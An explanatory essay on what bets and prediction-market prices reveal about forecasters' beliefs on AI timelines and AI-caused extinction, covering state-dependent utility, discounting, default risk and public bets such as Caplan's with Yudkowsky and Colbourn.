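The odds cannot be read directly as a probability in Holden Karnofsky's bet with Bryan Caplan on world output. Karnofsky's break-even probability is 17% if a dollar is worth the same to him whether he wins or loses. But suppose that he can win only if output quadruples, that it would otherwise double by 2044, and that his own spending would keep pace with it. With logarithmic utility, a dollar is then worth half as much to him if he wins as if he loses, and his break-even probability rises to 29%. Karnofsky may therefore be much more confident of winning than the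 odds suggest, unless he was thinking of a halving of world output, which would also win him the bet but leave him badly in need of the money.

### Why can't an onlooker work out both numbers?

The natural response is to watch someone make many bets and work out p and k separately. This fails because the two numbers affect small bets only through the product of k and the odds p/(1 − p). All of these people will accept and refuse exactly the same small bets on transformative AI as Nadia does:

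| Credence in transformative AI | Value of a dollar afterwards, compared with its value otherwise |
|---|---|
| 50% | one-tenth |
| 25% | three-tenths |
| 9% | the same |
| 3% | three times |

Larger bets don't solve the problem either. A footnote in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) gives a general method for showing this, taken from the economist Edi Karni. Suppose you pick any positive number for each outcome, multiply the outcome's probability by it, and divide the utility of everything in that outcome by the same number. Once the new probabilities are scaled to add up to 100%, they and the new utilities predict exactly the same choices as the old ones, whatever the stakes.

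Assuming that a dollar has a constant value unless there is evidence against it is arbitrary, as the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 with an example in which people bet in two currencies and the uncertain event is the exchange rate. Computing time can serve as the second currency. Say an hour of it costs $1 now and will cost 10 cents after transformative AI. Someone who will bet on transformative AI at even odds in dollars, but no worse, will risk one hour of computing only to win at least ten, because each hour they win will be worth a tenth as many dollars as each hour they might lose. The same choices imply a credence of 50% if a dollar keeps its value and 9% if an hour of computing does.

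### Mr. Smith's wife

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out conditions under which a person's choices seem to fix a single probability for every event. The economist Robert Aumann sent him a troubling case in which Mr. Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her, and Smith would value money differently without her. Baccelli makes Smith a surgeon, so that his opinion of her chances is worth knowing, and imagines four ways he might react to her death.

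The cautious husband becomes averse to risk if his wife dies. To him, x dollars are worth x if she lives and √x if she dies. Suppose he thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, and he can choose between a ticket that pays $100 if she dies and one that pays $100 if some other event happens. That event has a 10% probability and can happen only if she survives. He will choose the second ticket, which is worth 10 to him (0.1 × 100), over the first, which is worth 5 (0.5 × √100). If the prize is $9 instead, he will bet on her death, because that ticket is now worth 1.5 to him and the other is worth 0.9. Read as probabilities, his choices imply that her death is less likely than the other event when the prize is $100 and more likely when it is $9.

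Suppose a husband would give up worldly things if his wife died, and would then want to have less money. He would turn down even a free ticket that paid out on her death. If we read his refusal as a probability judgment, he considers her death less likely than an impossible event.

A husband who would be too devastated by his wife's death to care about money or anything else won't pay a cent for a ticket that pays out if she dies. He would make the same choice if he were certain that she would live.

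The downhearted husband would carry on after his wife's death but enjoy everything half as much. If he thinks she has a 50% chance of dying, he will bet as if it were 33%.

The cautious and ascetic husbands break Savage's conditions, so an onlooker could notice that something was wrong with their bets. The devastated and downhearted husbands meet all of his conditions, so his method gives each of them a precise but wrong probability. Nadia and Omar are in the downhearted husband's position. Baccelli concludes that even when people meet all of Savage's conditions, we can safely infer from their choices only that they give an event a probability above zero if they care whether they win money when it happens.

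Savage replied that "$50 and my wife is alive" and "$50 and my wife is dead" are different prizes. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory would then require Smith to rank impossible bets, such as one that delivers "$50 and my wife is alive" even if the operation kills her.

### Baccelli's way out

Baccelli favours a method that goes back to Karni and the economist David Schmeidler. It measures the value of money through questions whose answers don't depend on the person's own forecast.

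Nadia's ordinary bets show that her acceptable odds on transformative AI are 1 to 10. We then ask her to imagine that a fair coin will decide whether it arrives. Would she rather have an extra $100 if it does, or an extra $10 if it doesn't? If she is indifferent, a dollar is worth a tenth as much to her after transformative AI. Dividing her betting odds of 1/10 by this relative value of 1/10 gives odds of 1 to 1, so her credence is 50%. The method also requires that if she prefers one gamble to another given that transformative AI arrives, she does so in both her real choices and her answers about the coin.

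An earlier version, in Schmeidler, Karni and Vind's *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983), also used preferences under an imagined probability, but the researcher had to choose that probability. Karni and Philippe Mongin pointed out in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) that this choice is arbitrary, so the earlier method doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Karni and Schmeidler's method avoids the problem by having people compare prospects with different imagined probabilities. For example, a researcher might ask Nadia whether she would rather have $100 in a world where transformative AI is certain to come or nothing in a world where it is certain not to.

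Nobody can offer Nadia that choice or the coin. Baccelli argues that any complete solution, whatever the method, needs evidence about preferences that no choice could reveal. Other economists had hoped to rely on choices alone by studying people who can influence the event, since what they do to bring it about or prevent it also shows how much they care. That doesn't help much with an ordinary forecaster, who can't influence when transformative AI arrives. The question is still open, because Baccelli later argues in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019) that the problem can be solved even for people without such influence.

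The hypothetical method helps even in the case of the devastated husband. His answers would show that he wouldn't care about money if his wife died, so nobody would mistake his indifference for confidence that she will live. But they still wouldn't show how likely he thinks her death is.

An advocate of betting could fairly object that people ask for bets because they don't trust what forecasters say, yet this method depends on what Nadia says about an imaginary coin. If we believe her about the coin, we might as well ask for her credence. A bluffer could also explain away almost any refusal by claiming that money will soon be worthless.

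If Nadia puts transformative AI at 50% and refuses to back it at even money because a dollar will be worth a tenth as much to her if it arrives, she should be eager to bet against it at even money. She would lose the bet only if AI arrived, when she would hardly need the money, and collect only if it didn't, when the money would be worth more to her. If she refuses that side too, k doesn't explain that refusal, and she needs another reason, such as dislike of the hassle.

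### Are betting odds what credence is?

Some philosophers think the problem with reading odds as probabilities goes beyond the value of money. In a 2007 paper, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who has beliefs about the mountains around him but doesn't prefer any outcome to any other, so he has credences but no betting odds. If such a monk is possible, a credence can't be the same thing as a willingness to bet.

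*When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (Bradley and Leitgeb, 2006) describes a case called Forgery. Someone tosses a fair coin and then offers you a bet on heads. The bet uses real money if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, someone has secretly swapped all the banknotes, yours and the bookie's, for perfect fakes. You know this but can't tell the notes apart, so the offer gives you no information about the coin. Your credence in heads should stay at 50%, yet you should refuse the bet at any odds, because you can lose real money but win only fakes.

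Bradley and Leitgeb attribute the gap to a correlation between the size of the bet and the outcome. They call this a "very peculiar" position to be in, but it may be common for people betting on AI. Nadia would win real money, but $100 after transformative AI would be worth only as much to her as $10 without it.

Bradley and Leitgeb designed the forgery case to answer an argument about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which a coin toss decides how often someone is woken. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, found Bradley and Leitgeb's answer unconvincing, but the forgery case still works as an example without the puzzle.

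In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) consider the most fundamental objection to be that a bet can change the probability it is meant to measure. You may be confident that you will fall asleep tonight, but if you bet on it, you might lie awake trying. Ramsey saw this problem in 1926 and compared it to measuring an electric field by putting a charge into it, which changes the field.

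Some AI forecasters can influence the outcomes they bet on. An engineer who bets that her own company's model will pass an exam by June has a new reason to work on exam questions, and if she bets that it will fail, she has a reason not to. If the stake is large enough, she could take either side without a strong opinion about what would have happened had she not bet. A $100 bet between two bloggers about 2035 does not have this effect.

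Offering a bet can also interfere by giving away information, as when a stranger who may have seen the exam results offers to sell a ticket on them. Rabinowicz and Eriksson add a harder case, which affects de Finetti's own method. Suppose Ana gives the model a 40% chance of passing, and a bookie who she knows has seen the result asks her to name a price for a ticket that pays $100 if it passed. He will then decide whether she buys or sells at that price. She doesn't yet know which he will choose, so his request gives her no reason to change her 40%. But if she names $40, he will make her buy if the model has failed and sell if it has passed, so her expected loss is $48 (0.6 × $40 + 0.4 × $60). No price between $0 and $100 would bring her expected loss below $40, so she wouldn't deal at any of them, even though her credence is perfectly good.

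Rabinowicz and Eriksson conclude that what a person will bet on a claim depends on how likely they think the claim would be if they made the bet, given that they had the chance to make it. This equals their plain credence only if neither the offer nor the bet affects how likely they think the claim is.

### The best defence of the betting account

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that betting odds can measure credences, though he gave up the claim that credences are betting odds. A thermometer works only over a certain range of temperatures, but we can rely on it within that range. On this view, betting odds can still measure credences in other cases, even though they fail to in the cases of the monk and the forged banknotes.

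Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that a thermometer's range is known, whereas a suspicious offer can interfere with a bet on any subject. They also consider whether a person's betting disposition is real but disappears when tested, like a live wire whose circuit breaker trips when anyone touches it. They find this idea attractive but odd, because such failures ought to be rare, and interference with bets could be the norm. They would define belief by its whole role, which includes tracking the truth as well as guiding action.

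Their reply is strong against anyone who wants to define credence, but weaker against an onlooker who wants to know what one person thinks about AI. The onlooker can usually check for interference by finding out who offered the bet, whether that person could have known more, and whether the bettor works on the system in question. If two outsiders bet a small sum on a benchmark, and the result won't change what either of them can afford, the odds still give a reasonable bound on each person's credence. Bradley and Leitgeb accept this much, since they say credences should guide bets, other things being equal.

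For transformative AI, other things usually aren't equal, and an onlooker needs at least a rough estimate of k from the bettor's job, savings and stated expectations. Some payment methods aim to remove the effect of utility. But an onlooker who doesn't know k can still learn from a change in the odds. Suppose Nadia's acceptable odds on transformative AI rise from 1 to 10 to 1 to 5 after a new model comes out. Taken at face value, those odds imply probabilities of 9% and 17%. Neither figure is her credence, but if k hasn't changed, her true odds must have doubled, which in her case moves her credence from 50% to 67%. The inference fails if the new model also changed what she expects a dollar to be worth.

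## What do bets on human extinction reveal?

A ticket that pays $100 if AI kills everyone is worth nothing to its owner, who will be dead when it pays. Even someone who is 99% sure of extinction shouldn't pay a cent for one, and should be willing to sell one for a dollar, since no buyer could collect. Reading those prices as probabilities would lead to the conclusion that nobody expects extinction. This is the extreme case of state-dependent utility, where k is zero.

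The same thing happens whenever a disaster would prevent the payment. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of ways to reward honest answers, gives the example of a firm that wants an estimate of its own chance of going bankrupt this quarter. If the firm pays only after the quarter ends, the respondent does best to report zero, whatever the true risk. The review adds that experts on pandemics will find the prospect of rewards after a global catastrophe "not engaging".

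### Paying the pessimist first

The usual solution is for the optimist to pay now and the pessimist to pay back a larger sum on an agreed date if people are still alive. A pessimist who is right has at least had the use of the money. The economist Garett Jones, writing on Econlib in 2012, called this "uninsurance", because the pessimist collects the premium at the start and pays out only if things turn out fine.

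Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 up front in a bet on whether "nonaligned" AI (AI that isn't acting as people intended) will end the world before January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2017). If there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth on that date, Caplan wins and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. If either man has died, his heirs take his place.

In 2026 Caplan made the same bet with Greg Colbourn, who already had a similar one with Vasco Grilo. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030.

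To see what Colbourn's acceptance implies, let s be his probability that humanity survives until the repayment, T years away, and let r be his real discount rate. If r is 5%, he values $105 next year (in today's prices) the same as $100 now, assuming he will certainly be alive to spend either. A payment of $500 in T years then costs him the equivalent of 500/(1 + r)^T today, and he makes it only if humanity survives. He gains from the bet if

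250 > s × 500/(1 + r)^T,

which simplifies to

s < (1 + r)^T / 2.

Colbourn's bet had about 3.7 years to run and Yudkowsky's had 13, so the lowest chance of extinction at which each man should accept is as follows:

| Real discount rate | Colbourn (3.7 years) | Yudkowsky (13 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 46% | 35% |
| 5% | 40% | 6% |
| 10% | 29% | Gains even with no risk |
| 20% | 2% | Gains even with no risk |

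The top row shows the bet at face value. At least one AI forecaster read the $100 and $200 as odds of 2 to 1, and inferred that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom by 2030 above two-thirds. Yudkowsky pointed out that the odds are even, because half of the $200 only repays the $100 Caplan gave him.

The other rows show how little an onlooker can learn without knowing r. Nobody has measured Colbourn's discount rate, so his acceptance could mean that he thinks extinction before 2030 is about as likely as not, or only that he would rather have $250 now than $500 later, as someone with high-interest debt might.

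Caplan thinks the new bet is a much better deal for him than the old one, because he'll double his money in under four years. He argues that people who expect doom should also like it better, since AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected. But that doesn't follow, because the new bet is only worth taking for people who expect a much higher risk of extinction. At a discount rate of 2%, Yudkowsky needed to expect a risk of at least 3.3% per year, and Colbourn needs to expect at least 15%. A pessimist whose estimate had tripled from 4% to 12% a year should have accepted the first bet and should refuse the second.

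### Which discount rate?

Impatience can also distort forecasts of events that people will live to see. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examines forecasts of events that could happen at any time, where forecasters don't know when they will be rewarded. Forecasters who discount the future then have an incentive to misreport what they expect, and the paper found strong evidence that they respond to this incentive. It considers four remedies and concludes that honest reports are inherently hard to reward in such cases.

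Asking Colbourn how impatient he is wouldn't be enough to fill in the formula, because fear of extinction itself makes people impatient. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people therefore underinvest in preventing extinction, because a greater danger makes any long-term investment look less attractive, including one that would reduce the danger.

Suppose a man discounts the future by 5% a year for ordinary reasons and also thinks there is a 10% risk of extinction each year. The right rate to put into the formula is 5%, at which he should accept Colbourn's terms only if he thinks extinction by 2030 is at least 40% likely. He thinks it is 32% likely, so he should refuse. However, because of the extinction risk, he will want about $117 next year in place of $100 now (105/0.9). An onlooker who learned this and used 17% instead would calculate a threshold of 12% and wrongly expect him to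 accept. The onlooker would have counted the extinction risk twice, in the discount rate and in the 32%.

### A bet or a loan?

In a comment on Caplan's post, Scott Sumner said he thought the bet was just a loan, apart from the public debate, since nobody will have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

That is a serious objection. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 at 4% above inflation, he would owe about $167 in 2030 instead of $200, and extinction would cancel either debt. He should then prefer the loan, whether he puts extinction at 1% or 99%. At 6% above inflation he would owe $213 and should prefer the bet, whatever probability he gives. The two options cost the same at about 5.5%. His probability of extinction affects whether he should want money now on such terms, but not whether he should get it from the bet or a loan.

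Much the same is true of the optimist. Caplan said his bet with Yudkowsky was primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his $100 by 2030 without betting. If he would otherwise have kept the money invested until 2030, extinction would wipe out the investment as well as Yudkowsky's debt to him. In that case, he should make the bet if he expects to earn a real return of less than 5.5% elsewhere, even if he is terrified of AI.

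The bet puts an upper limit on his probability of extinction only if he would otherwise have spent the $100. The table's figures are then maximums instead of minimums. At a discount rate of 2%, his probability should be at most 35% for the bet with Yudkowsky and 46% for the bet with Colbourn. Someone fairly worried about extinction could still be under either limit.

His written statements are far stronger. In 2017 he called real interest rates of 5.5% "highly unlikely" but still vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. If "highly unlikely" means 5% and "vastly" means ten times, he put the chance of doomsday at 0.5% or less. In 2026 he said he scoffs at the prospect of AI-driven extinction.

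The gap is even larger for Grilo. In 2024 he gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, in return for €20,000 adjusted for inflation in January 2028 if Colbourn or any of his heirs are still alive. As he explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he expected his investments to return 5% a year, so he needed a 60% chance of getting the whole payment to do as well from the bet. He could therefore have taken it while thinking extinction up to 40% likely, but his own guess was one in ten million per year.

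### Yudkowsky's reasons

Yudkowsky explained his motives under Caplan's post. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one that AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol at Go and one that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. Caplan had won all of his bets. Yudkowsky wanted to exploit "Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability and my amazing bet-losing ability" by having Caplan bet that the world would survive. The terms required Caplan to mention, when he announced the bet, that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed.

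This was a joke, though one commenter took it half seriously. If Yudkowsky thought there was a minuscule chance that Caplan's record had some influence on events, he could regard the bet as very cheap insurance. If he had been certain that humanity would survive, the bet would have cost him $55 in present value at a discount rate of 2%, or $6 at 5%. Many people would pay $6 for a good joke and some publicity for a cause they care about.

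Yudkowsky wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part. But he added that people might draw conclusions from his gut feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's powers. That feeling suggests he considered doom by 2030 a real possibility, and it is better evidence than the $100. It isn't a numerical estimate, though, and he has generally been reluctant to give numbers for AI timelines.

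Another commenter complained that the sums were trivial compared with what either man would earn over the life of the bet, so making it cost them little. Colbourn's $250 is similarly small. With a discount rate of 5%, the bet is worthwhile for him on money alone only if he thinks the chance of extinction is at least 40%. If making the bet in public is worth $150 to him, that threshold falls to 4%.

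### What Colbourn has said about money

Colbourn's discussion of his bet with Grilo suggests a rough discount rate for the formula. He had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan, but he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, with a risk that the rate would rise above 15%. At 10%, a €10,000 loan would have cost him about €14,200 by January 2028, and at 15% about €16,700. He agreed to pay €20,000 plus inflation. A critic told him he could do strictly better by borrowing.

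Colbourn replied that his main motive was signalling. He wanted to back his view with money, and hoped that others would take the danger as seriously as he did. He thought a smaller sum would have less impact because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet.

Two other things he said would make his discount rate very high. He expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double over the period if humanity survived. Someone who can more than double their money should borrow on these terms even if there is no risk of extinction. The critic who had recommended borrowing similarly argued that such a person would be betting on high returns and not really on doom. Colbourn also believed that money given to PauseAI immediately was worth far more than twice that amount in 2028. By the formula, that belief would also justify the bet at any probability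 of survival.

But Colbourn probably wouldn't value early donations so highly unless he expected the danger to come soon. So his bets are good evidence that he is very worried about AI, even though they don't imply any particular probability. His comments are a better guide to that. He put the chance of doom at 50% in one place and "maybe 60%" in another. Grilo understood him to have a median date for extinction slightly after January 2028, which means Colbourn expected to lose a little money on that bet.

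### Will the pessimist pay?

One of Caplan's readers thought the most important question was whether both men, or their estates, would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it. The risk of default changes what accepting the bet reveals about each man's beliefs. Suppose both think there is an 80% chance that Colbourn will pay if humanity survives. With a discount rate of 5%, the probability of extinction at which the bet breaks even falls from 40% to 25%. Colbourn can then accept while thinking extinction only 25% likely, and Caplan should accept only if he thinks it no more likely than that.

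A bettor who is nearly certain that the world will end before 2030 is more likely to default, because he has little reason to keep any money for afterwards. The terms also attract people who never mean to repay, whatever they think of AI. One commenter said he was wary of these bets because a true believer could hardly accept them in good faith. Colbourn answered that he valued his reputation more than the sums involved, and that grabbing short-term gains at everyone's expense is the attitude that caused the danger.

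Jones thought the main obstacle was whether the pessimist could be trusted to repay, rather than the apocalypse itself. He suggested that for every dollar received today, a pessimist with collateral might have to promise $2 in 12 years, and one without it perhaps $4. At a 5% discount rate, the first should accept if they think the chance of extinction by then is at least about 10%, and the second only if they think it is at least about 55%. Two people who both think extinction is 30% likely could therefore give opposite answers if only one of them has a house to offer as collateral.

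Cash collateral would leave Colbourn with less money to spend before the end than if he had never bet. If he receives $250 from Caplan but puts $500 in a locked account to guarantee his payment, he has $250 less to spend. A critic of his bet with Grilo, drawing on an argument by Yudkowsky, told him he would do better to give his own money to PauseAI than to lock up twice as much to raise the same amount. A house is better collateral because Colbourn can live in it or rent it out in the meantime. He was willing to offer one, but was told that the contract probably wouldn't be enforceable.

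Even without collateral, the payment helps a pessimist only if it changes what he does before the end. The formula assumes that he spends it. Someone with $100,000 in savings that he doesn't intend to touch will probably leave Caplan's $250 in the bank as well. If the world ends, he dies with $100,250 instead of $100,000, and if it doesn't, he is $250 poorer. He should refuse the bet even if he is 99% sure of extinction, so his refusal wouldn't show that he had any doubts. (Caplan's answer is that sincere pessimists would be borrowing and spending heavily already.)

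The pessimist can't get credit for being right, either, because nobody would be alive to give it. If humanity survives, Yudkowsky's loss will be widely known. Any reputation he gains from the bet has to come before 2030, from people who admire him for making it.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Under Caplan's terms, Yudkowsky loses if AI kills nearly everyone but leaves some people alive on the surface of the Earth. One reader thought Caplan would win easily, because even a nuclear war started by an AI wouldn't kill everyone on the surface. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe that some people survive may therefore refuse the bet, so a refusal isn't necessarily a sign of optimism.

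An acceptance can mislead in the other direction, by overstating how likely the pessimist thinks extinction from AI is. The formula concerns the chance that he will have to hand over money he still cares about. After a collapse of society he might not have to pay, and if AI has made everyone rich he might not notice the $500. Suppose Colbourn thinks there is a 15% chance of extinction by 2030 and a 30% chance of one of these other outcomes. With a discount rate of 5%, he should accept, because the two add up to more than 40%. The cause of extinction doesn't matter either, since a plague would cancel the debt as well as AI would. Caplan said he would have been happy to bet on the end of the world from any cause at the same odds.

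Yudkowsky apparently has an older bet on whether humanity would survive a dangerous AI. A commenter on Caplan's post reports having paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he put the chance of that outcome at 1% or less. He could have thought such an AI would almost certainly destroy the world, or that nobody would ever build one. The bet doesn't reveal which of these he believed, although his writing does.

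## What do prediction-market prices and positions say about AI forecasts?

Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky each knew whom they were betting against. On a prediction market, people mostly bet against strangers, and all their trades together set a price that onlookers can see.

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether an AI system will pass a certain exam by December. A "yes" pays $1 if one does, and a "no" pays $1 otherwise. Ana offers 20 cents for a "yes" and Ben offers 80 cents for a "no", so the exchange matches them, holds their dollar and pays it to the winner in December. If Ana changes her mind before then, she can sell her "yes" at the current price. The prices of "yes" and "no" should add up to about $1. If the pair cost only 90 cents, anyone could buy both and be sure of a 10-cent profit.

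Ana risks 20 cents to win 80, so her break-even probability is 20%, the same as the price. If a new model convinces most traders that a pass is 40% likely, they'll buy "yes" until it costs about 40 cents. This is the usual reason for reading a price as a probability. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, reads prices this way for inflation contracts on Kalshi, an American real-money exchange, with caveats about fees, attitudes to risk, thin trading and differences of opinion. Most of these caveats matter more for AI than for inflation.

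Thin trading is the simplest problem. If the best offer to buy "yes" is 10 cents and the best offer to sell is 30, a website may show 20 cents, though nobody can trade at that price. Neither someone who gives the event a 12% chance nor someone who gives it 28% would expect to profit from accepting either offer, so their views don't change the displayed price.

### What do the AI contracts pay on?

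Contracts about AI products have become common on Kalshi and on Polymarket, an exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, according to The Information. Many are about the near future, such as when a company will release a model. In 2025, Polymarket ran monthly contracts on which company would have the best AI model, and settled them using a leaderboard where users compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one. The price of such a contract depends on which company traders expect to be ahead. It could be the same whether every company's models were improving quickly or hardly at all, so it isn't evidence about AI timelines.

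A contract about something more distant still has to pay on an event that the exchange can check. Suppose one pays $1 if a leading company announces by the end of 2027 that it has built AGI. A trader thinks there is a 5% chance that a company will build AGI by then and, if one does, a 60% chance that it will say so. If none does, she thinks there is a 4% chance that one will claim it has. The contract is worth 6.8 cents to her (0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 4), and more than half of that comes from the chance of a false announcement.

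### Whose belief is the price?

Even when a contract is perfectly worded, its price may differ from traders' average belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), the economist Charles Manski worked out how large the difference can be. He assumed that traders have limited budgets unrelated to their beliefs and care only about their expected winnings. Such traders bet their whole budget on one side, however small the advantage they see.

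At a price of 20 cents, $100 buys 500 "yes" contracts or 125 "no" contracts. Each "yes" contract is matched with a "no" contract, so the market balances only if four times as much money is on "no" as on "yes". The price therefore settles at 20 cents when a fifth of the money belongs to people who think the probability is above 20%. More generally, the price equals the share of the money that belongs to people who think the probability is higher than the price.

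Many different sets of beliefs satisfy that condition. Four-fifths of the traders could be certain that the event won't happen while the rest think it barely more than 20% likely, in which case the average credence is about 4%. Or four-fifths could be just under 20% while the rest are certain that it will happen, which gives an average of about 36%. For any price π, the average credence must lie between

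π² and 2π − π².

At a price of 50 cents, the average credence could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, while at 95 cents it must be between 90% and almost 100%. Manski concludes that prices close to zero or a dollar are very informative. This is true in percentage points, but at 5 cents the average credence could still be anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%. If the contract is about a disaster, people would need to take very different precautions at those two probabilities.

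Traders may also learn from the price, and their opinions can move a long way towards it without changing it. Someone who sees a price of 20 cents and lowers her probability of "yes" from 60% to 40% will still put all her money on "yes", so her change of opinion doesn't move the price.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called an earlier version of Manski's paper "something of a red herring". It argued that nobody had claimed the price was the traders' average belief, only that the price predicts events well, and that Manski hadn't offered a better way of combining what people know. That is a fair defence of using prices as forecasts, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the traders think.

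The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, took on the question about beliefs directly. Few people would bet everything they have because they see a one-point advantage, and Manski's wide range depends on their doing so. Wolfers and Zitzewitz began instead with logarithmic utility. A trader with wealth y and credence q will then buy

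y × (q − π) / (π × (1 − π))

contracts at a price of π. With $1,000, a credence of 24% and a price of 20 cents, that is 250 contracts for $50. At a credence of 28%, it is 500 contracts. Because demand grows in proportion to the gap between credence and price, the optimists' and pessimists' trades balance exactly at the average credence, provided that each person counts in proportion to their wealth.

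Later work adds further kinds of average. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, studied people who trade repeatedly with an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to buy or sell. If the traders have exponential utility, under which a person bets the same sum on a given advantage whether rich or poor, the price ends at the geometric mean of their credences. Here are the prices that ten equally wealthy traders would produce under each assumption (with the geometric mean scaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to $1, and leaving out any effect of the market maker's own position):

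| The ten traders' credences | Average credence | Price if they care only about average winnings | Price with logarithmic utility | Price with exponential utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 90%, eight at 5% | 22% | 20 cents | 22 cents | 13 cents |
| Two at 25%, eight at 1% | 6% | 20 cents | 6 cents | 2 cents |

Someone who saw a price of 20 cents and knew nothing about the traders' attitudes to risk couldn't tell these two groups apart.

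Wolfers and Zitzewitz think that prices in real markets are usually close to traders' average belief. They modelled traders with several common utility functions and credences that covered a range of ten percentage points, and the price was typically within one point of the average. On the eve of the 2004 American election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win, according to polls. Every distribution of beliefs they fitted to those two facts had an average close to 55%.

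But they also say that the agreement may fail when beliefs vary widely, especially when traders form two camps. This describes the dispute about AGI rather well. They also found the smallest errors at prices near 50 cents, and a contract on a dramatic AI event in the next year or two will usually trade well below that.

Weighting by wealth can matter even more. Suppose one trader with $1 million gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance, and a hundred traders with $1,000 each give it 10%. If they all have logarithmic utility, the price will be 55 cents, although the traders' average forecast is less than 11%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that the weighting could make prices more accurate if people who forecast well grow richer. So far, though, traders could only have grown rich by being right about things other than AGI.

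Two more of their assumptions are doubtful for AI. The first is that the event affects a trader's wealth only through the contract. If everyone in the market were like Nadia, who gives transformative AI a 50% chance but expects a dollar to be worth a tenth as much to her afterwards, "yes" would trade at about 9 cents, provided trades were small. The second is that nobody has to wait for the money. Dalen (2025), in *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets*, describes prices as "discounted, risk-neutral probabilities". In finance, "risk-neutral" probabilities already include what a dollar is worth in each outcome, and "discounted" means reduced to account for the wait.

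### Three years without interest

A trader who gives an event a 5% chance expects a "no" contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, to pay 95 cents on average. If it pays in three years, and she could earn 4% a year elsewhere while the exchange pays no interest, the contract is worth only 0.95/1.04³, or 84 cents, to her today, so she won't buy it at 85 cents. Traders who think the chance is 5% may therefore leave the price of "yes" near 16 cents.

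She won't buy "yes" at 16 cents either. Anyone who does could also earn 4% elsewhere, so they must think "yes" at least 18% likely. The price then reflects the beliefs of a few enthusiasts, and the sceptics' disagreement hardly affects it. The sceptics might still buy "no" if they expected the price of "yes" to fall soon, because they could sell early at a profit. But that is a bet on what other traders will do, and those traders may also be waiting.

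The highest price at which "yes" can stay, if everyone else gives the event a probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)/(1 + r)^T,

where r is the return available elsewhere and T is the number of years. People who expect AI shares to do well will have a high r. If the trader above expected 10% a year from her shares, she would pay only 71 cents for a "no", and "yes" could stay at 29 cents.

This can make prices imply an AI timeline that hardly any trader believes. Angelini compares inflation contracts with different thresholds. If a contract on inflation above 0.2% costs 70 cents and one on inflation above 0.3% costs 40 cents, the difference implies a 30% chance that inflation falls between the two. Someone could do the same with contracts on AGI arriving by different dates. Now suppose that nearly everyone thinks AGI is impossible, but a few enthusiasts will buy "yes" at almost any price. With a 4%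 return available elsewhere, "yes" can stay at 4 cents for a one-year contract, 11 cents for a three-year contract and 32 cents for a ten-year contract. Subtracting these prices seems to show a 4% chance of AGI in the first year, 7% in the next two and 21% in the seven after that. Angelini's own analysis largely avoids this problem because it uses prices from no more than 30 days before the result, when the interest comes to about a third of a cent.

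Exchanges can remove most of the distortion by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing this in 2024, at about 4% a year, and Polymarket introduced a similar payment on some of its long-dated contracts in 2025. The remaining distortion depends on the gap between the exchange's rate and the return traders could earn elsewhere. If the exchange pays 3% and a trader could earn 4% elsewhere, she will pay up to 92 cents for "no", so "yes" can stay no higher than 8 cents. Anyone reading a long-dated AI price therefore needs to know whether that contract earned interest at the time.

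### What does one trader's position imply?

A position belongs to one person, and its size is some evidence of how confident that person is. The usual benchmark is the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. It gives the same stakes as logarithmic utility. Someone with credence p who can buy "yes" at price q should spend a share of wealth

f = (p − q)/(1 − q),

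so an onlooker who knows f can work backwards to

p = q + f × (1 − q).

If Ana puts 5% of her wealth into "yes" at 20 cents, and that is the full Kelly amount, her credence is 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 24%. Many bettors stake half the Kelly amount, because the full amount makes their wealth swing too much. If Ana does this, the full amount would be 10% of her wealth, and her credence is 28%.

For someone who buys "no", the formula becomes p = q × (1 − f). Ben's 5% stake on "no" at 80 cents implies a credence of 19% in the event. The same stake implies a credence four points above the price of "yes" for Ana but only one point below it for Ben, because when "no" already costs 80 cents, a small disagreement with the market is enough to justify a large purchase.

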